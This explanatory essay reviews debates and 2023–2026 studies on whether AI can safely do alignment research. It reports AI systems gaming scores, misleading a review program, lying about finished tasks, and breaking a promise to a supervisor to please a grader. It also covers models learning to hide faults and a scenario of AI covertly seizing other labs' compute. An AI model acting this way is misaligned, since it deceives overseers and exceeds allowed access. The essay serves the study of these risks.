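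Another commenter agreed that scaling without limit is dangerous, but thought developers could stop early and keep AI near human level until somebody had solved the remaining safety problems. In the commenter's view, training on human data and then reinforcing good behaviour already gives people a mostly aligned intelligence "that can help". If people can use that help to avoid building a demon, they don't need to work out how to align one.

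The reply was fairly sympathetic. Its writer agreed that humanity could do this if it got organized, and thought that aiming for it would add a sizable chance of success, but didn't expect it to happen by default. This objection is very different from Yudkowsky's, because the writer left open that the AI might help but doubted that people would stop for long enough to use it.

The defender of stopping then suggested that AIs matching the best humans in a handful of areas would be enough to end the race, and that getting there was "probably not too dangerous". Thousands of AIs highly skilled in programming and security research could take over most networked computers, or secretly take over other labs' computing power and fake an "AI winter", a period in which progress seems to dry up. This plan would require a breakthrough comparable to AlphaGo in training AI programmers, and whoever carried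 it out would have to fix the security holes before a second group used them.

This plan comes close to proving Yudkowsky's claim that an AI too weak to be dangerous couldn't stop the race either. An AI workforce that can seize most of the world's computers is dangerous however good or bad it is at philosophy or physics, and people would have to trust it before doing the research that the pause was meant to allow. An agreement between labs or governments would avoid this problem, but it would need the kind of coordination the sceptical commenter didn't expect.

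### Would people notice a bad assistant?

One commenter thought people would probably get some warning, because abilities develop unevenly and an AI is likely to be bad at manipulation before it's good at it. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had already shared violent fantasies. The commenter worried most that developers would suppress the expression of violence without removing the intent.

One commenter replied that training against visible faults also trains a model to hide them, so deceit would get harder to spot. Another reader made a similar argument about agents with lasting goals. Such an agent benefits from getting around rules that interfere with its goal. If developers patch every case they notice, they favour agents that break the rules secretly. Pope had observed that ChatGPT doesn't try to jailbreak itself, but this reader pointed out that ChatGPT had no reason to try because it had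 no lasting goal.

These are guesses about what training would select for, and nobody in the exchange had an experiment to support them. But they do explain how training that isn't itself adversarial could produce a deceptive assistant.

When a critic said that people had almost no idea what kind of thinking RLHF produces inside a model, Pope partly disagreed. He thought current models were pretty much aligned for their level of ability, and were getting more aligned as they improved. He said researchers had some ideas about what goes on inside, but agreed that "we don't know much here". That's a substantial concession if people will rely on these models to judge alignment work.

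A more hopeful commenter wrote that ChatGPT was already beginning to help with its own alignment by recognising and explaining its failures. It had once chosen the death of all humanity over uttering a racial slur, and could now explain why that was the wrong choice. Another reader posted GPT-4's assessment of Pope's post. The assessment included the reasonable point that Pope assumes current methods will continue to dominate, but its suggestions for solving alignment mostly repeated what Pope had written. People could easily judge both outputs, because they knew that ChatGPT's old answer was absurd and could compare GPT-4's assessment with the post. It's much harder to judge an AI's answer to a question that nobody has settled.

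### The position in the 2025 book

Yudkowsky returned to the question in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book written with his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. They discuss a modest and an ambitious version of "superalignment", OpenAI's name for its plan to use AI on the alignment problem. In the modest version, AIs help people understand what goes on inside other AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares think this might work to some extent, but they don't think seeing a problem inside an AI tells anyone how to fix it. In the ambitious version, an AI solves alignment itself. They argue that an AI of merely human ability wouldn't manage it, and that nobody could trust one smart enough to succeed without having already solved alignment.

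This supplies the premise missing from Yudkowsky's answer on Bankless. It's also fairly close to what he told Patel in 2023, when he made an exception for interpretability. The argument is weaker if many smaller results can add up to a solution, because people could check some of them separately.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) called Yudkowsky and Soares's book the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom, but complained that it relies on vague theoretical arguments, illustrated with long parables and analogies, where readers would expect evidence. The three work at the AI company Mechanize and wrote partly to answer critics who say their work will destroy the world, so they are hardly neutral.

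That complaint also applies to the argument about AI help. Whether an AI becomes useful for alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to use depends on the abilities of actual systems, so Yudkowsky and Soares can't settle the question by reasoning about human-level and superhuman AI in general. But the book's lack of evidence, which Barnett and colleagues point out, doesn't show that the help will come first. Anyone who wants to rely on AI for this work also needs evidence, including some way to tell good alignment research from bad.

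## Later arguments and experiments on checking alignment research done by AI

In 2023 Pope and Yudkowsky had very few examples of AI systems doing alignment research, so they argued mostly from analogies. By late 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had put teams of AI agents to work on alignment problems and published the results. These experiments, and the arguments around them, bear on whether people can check the work and whether AI can provide useful help before it becomes seriously dangerous.

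### Easy to check, or just easier?

People who hope to hand alignment research to AI often point out that verification is easier than generation, as Patel did when he interviewed Yudkowsky. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) suspects that Christiano relies on a stronger claim, that verification is easy. Wentworth thinks this claim is badly wrong. He expects that if you researched a random object in your house in depth, such as a chair, you would find some way it makes your life worse. You didn't notice the flaw when you bought the chair, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix it. Wentworth expects alignment work by AIs to have similar hidden flaws, though he still thinks outsourcing most alignment work to AIs has a real chance of succeeding.

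One reader who sides with Christiano replied that only the weaker claim matters. A hidden flaw in a fridge, for example, is a reason to build your own only if building a better one is easier than spotting the flaw. Another defender of delegation argued that it's very hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but usually easy to confirm one that somebody claims to have found. AIs could therefore search each other's work for mistakes, and people would only have to check the mistakes the AIs report.

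That's a good answer for most work, including a lot of alignment research. But people can survive a bad fridge. Wentworth answered that one property is enough to block outsourcing if people's survival depends on it and they can't easily verify it. His candidates include whether an AI is strategically deceptive and whether its idea of "human" or "dead" extends to new situations the way ours does. AI reviewers that find nine out of ten holes would be a huge help to a software company, but a plan for aligning a superintelligence could fail because of the tenth. So even if checking is always easier than doing, people may get plenty of useful work out of AIs and still be unable to rely on the final answer.

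### Proofs, experiments and judgement

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) divides research by how people evaluate it. They judge "number-go-up" research by whether some measurement improved, and "normal science" by testing hypotheses against data or checking the mathematics. To evaluate "conceptual research", such as philosophy or futurism, they mostly have to think about it, and Carlsmith considers humanity's record there much weaker.

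Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research looks like normal science. He proposes automating that part first and using it to improve the methods for checking the conceptual part. The first big goal would be an AI that safely does every kind of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and Carlsmith thinks it's much easier. His proposal directly answers Yudkowsky's circularity argument, provided that the experimental work makes the conceptual work easier to judge.

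Checking an AI's work can take little effort when the work is a mathematical proof. If the AI writes the proof in a formal language, a computer can verify every step, and nobody has to trust the AI. Carlsmith is especially optimistic about automating alignment research that people can check with formal methods like this, with experiments, or with both.

People still have to decide what the proof should establish, though. Alignment researchers have no accepted formal definition of an aligned AI, and Yudkowsky had told Patel that writing down the right theorem would be most of the job. A commenter on Wentworth's post similarly said that stating formally what an ordinary program should do is often as much work as writing it. Formal proof could therefore let people accept very advanced work from an AI they don't trust, but only where they can state exactly what they want.

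### How honest research could still mislead

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, looked at a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to establish that the next one is safe. The authors work at the UK's AI Security Institute. They assume that the agents aren't scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a hidden goal, and argue that the plan could still end with people confidently deploying a misaligned AI. Their argument goes roughly like this:

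1. People can't directly measure whether a very advanced AI is aligned, because they'd have to put it where it could do serious harm and watch. They study substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results tell them about the real thing.
2. They have to combine many such results into one estimate of the risk. The results may all be wrong together, because they share models, methods and assumptions.
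3. Both are "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and which people judge badly in systematic ways. An AI that learns from those judgements will make errors that its reviewers miss.
4. These errors will probably be harder to catch than human ones. Training for approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the others. AIs also make mistakes a person wouldn't, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it. They may produce more research than anyone can read, or use arguments that nobody can follow.
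5. In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes. In this case people might discover the mistake only after deploying the AI.

A made-up example shows how much the second step matters. Suppose ten papers each double the odds that a new model is safe rather than scheming. Starting from even odds, ten independent papers reduce the chance that it's scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rest on the same assumption about how models behave, which has a 20% chance of being false, and that the papers are worthless if it is. The chance of scheming is then about 10%, a hundred times higher, even though nobody made a mistake in any individual paper.

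The fifth step draws on a note by Griffin (2026), a researcher at the institute, in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*. Griffin describes a trade-off between safe feedback and direct feedback. Developers who want an AI to make money can give it a virtual trading account, then a real one, then a company to run. The feedback gets more direct and the risk grows gradually. With superintelligence, the direct test of an alignment method is to build the superintelligence and see whether everyone dies. The decisive experiment exists but is unsafe to run, which explains better than Yudkowsky's comparison with sapphire did why some claims about alignment are hard to check. Griffin thinks a lot depends on whether researchers can find tests that are both fairly safe and fairly direct.

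Scalable oversight might get around the problem. It usually involves AIs helping people judge the work or splitting it into pieces that people can judge. For example, in a debate, two AIs argue over an answer until a person only has to settle one crucial point. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some pieces will still require difficult judgements, such as how relevant an experiment on a small model is to the next big one. They also think existing methods have no good way to recombine pieces whose errors are correlated. Carlsmith is unsure how much these methods can do, and finds it hard to imagine them helping average online crowd workers evaluate new string theory.

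Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how often any of this would happen. They cite plenty of errors by current models, including GPT-5.5 lying about having finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples, but admit that many of these are still fairly easy to catch. Human researchers also do fuzzy work badly. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who posts as rohinmshah, compares using AI for alignment research to hiring people. You want staff more competent than yourself, but you risk hiring someone whose work only looks good because you're bad at evaluating it. Shah thinks the risk is more severe with AI but sees the decision as the same kind. The comparison works less well for the final safety assessment, because a company can usually recover from a bad hire.

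### What happened when agents had a score to improve

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude agents the open research problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The problem stands in for humans supervising AIs smarter than themselves. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on the correct answers.

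Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' methods on new subjects. Both worked on mathematics, but only the better one worked on coding. When they tried one of the top methods in Anthropic's production training, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they didn't use the method as well as they could have.

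Both sides of the verification argument can find support in these results. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them. But the agents raised their scores in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some worked out the right answers to test questions by changing one answer at a time and seeing whether the score went up. On the coding problems, agents simply ran the programs they were supposed to judge. The researchers patched the environment and the agents found new tricks. People did catch these, which is reassuring, but they couldn't have reported any tricks they missed.

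A second Anthropic study took more precautions. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents work on ten known problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they're wrong). The agents proposed ways to train small models and tested each method on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

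closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

They combined these with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score for uneven progress. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps scores 40%, though the ordinary average is about 57%. If it makes no progress on one benchmark, it scores zero. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept another benchmark hidden from the agents.

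The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the problems, and the agents beat the best human idea on every one, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%. The comparison favoured the agents because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

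Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of it was rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods the researchers reported came from the cheating attempts.

They also tried something close to the process Pope and Belrose had described, in which each generation of AI helps control the next. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on a simulated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 had been working to improve the score on this kind of audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

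This is good evidence for Pope's view that people can supervise useful alignment research by AI, and is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can recognise any progress in the field. But the agents worked on failures that people had already described and knew how to test. Deception here meant stating something false under pressure, which is much easier to measure than deception that a model plans and carries out only when it won't be caught. Chen and colleagues doubt that their results extend to open-ended research that's hard to supervise.

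### Learning to please the grader

Scores are less useful if a model acts mainly to satisfy its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this at Apollo Research and OpenAI. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. They taught one copy that its grader rewards finishing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They taught the other copy the reverse. If the model follows the grader's preferences, the two copies should behave differently.

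*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports tests on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but can't finish its task without the tool. An earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

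Even if Pope is right that training isn't an adversary, it can evidently produce a model that puts its grader ahead of its developers. A research assistant like this would write whatever it expected its reviewers to approve of, and might behave well in safety tests for the same reason. The experiment doesn't show that released models favour their graders to the same extent, or that any of them has a secret long-term plan. It's also a decent example of alignment research that people can check, because Højmark and colleagues tested their method on other models they had trained to favour a known party, such as the user or the grader. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified that party.

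The result is a problem for one of the more detailed replies to Yudkowsky and Wentworth. Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, accepts that people can't grade every conclusion, and suggests training AIs in good research habits on questions where the graders have no strong opinions. Clymer hopes the habits will carry over to questions people can't grade. Developers could test the AIs by withholding everything published after 2020 and checking whether they rediscover the important results. Clymer says the approach works only if the models aren't already reasoning about how to get the highest possible score, and the late version of o3 seems to have been doing something very similar. One critic added that an AI might be able to identify which questions humans know how to evaluate, and be careful only with those.

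### Does the help come first?

Carlsmith expects that any AI able to take control from humanity could also do alignment research as well as the best humans. If so, somebody will probably have an AI capable of this research for at least a while before a disaster, and the difficulty will be getting the research from it safely. This is a useful answer to the worry that AI will master hacking long before it can do alignment research, though it is an expectation rather than a measured result.

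The reader who defended Christiano had another argument for using whatever help is available. Suppose nobody can slow AI down, and people have AIs twice as smart as themselves and need to align ones four times as smart. People should use the first AIs if they are aligned, and if they aren't, more research by humans alone probably won't change much. This argument leaves out the case that worries Bowkis and colleagues, where the AIs are honest but their research is wrong. People might then go ahead with a system they would otherwise have been too nervous to build.

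To be useful, AI also has to speed up enough of the work. In the discussion of Clymer's post, one participant guessed that AIs able to complete week-long machine learning tasks, but without interesting ideas of their own, could make safety research 5 to 10 times faster. If AI did its share of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, that share would have to be 80% for a fivefold speed-up and 90% for a tenfold one. The critic who replied doubted that such tasks make up anything like this share of "real alignment".

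Carlsmith worries that AI could speed up its own development so much that slow, scarce human researchers run out of time to make it safe. Developers' own evidence about this can be weak. In May METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and development, and found the report's conclusion inadequately supported. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used AI models. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of problems such as the sample size and the framing of the questions. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked one way AI could substantially speed up AI research.

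Some help with alignment has arrived before any catastrophe, as Pope expected, but alignment research may speed up less than AI development in general. The agents in the Chen study could try hundreds of ideas because each one took only about half an hour of training. Chen and colleagues warn that more serious failures may appear only when an AI works on its own for days, which would make every experiment slow and expensive. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.
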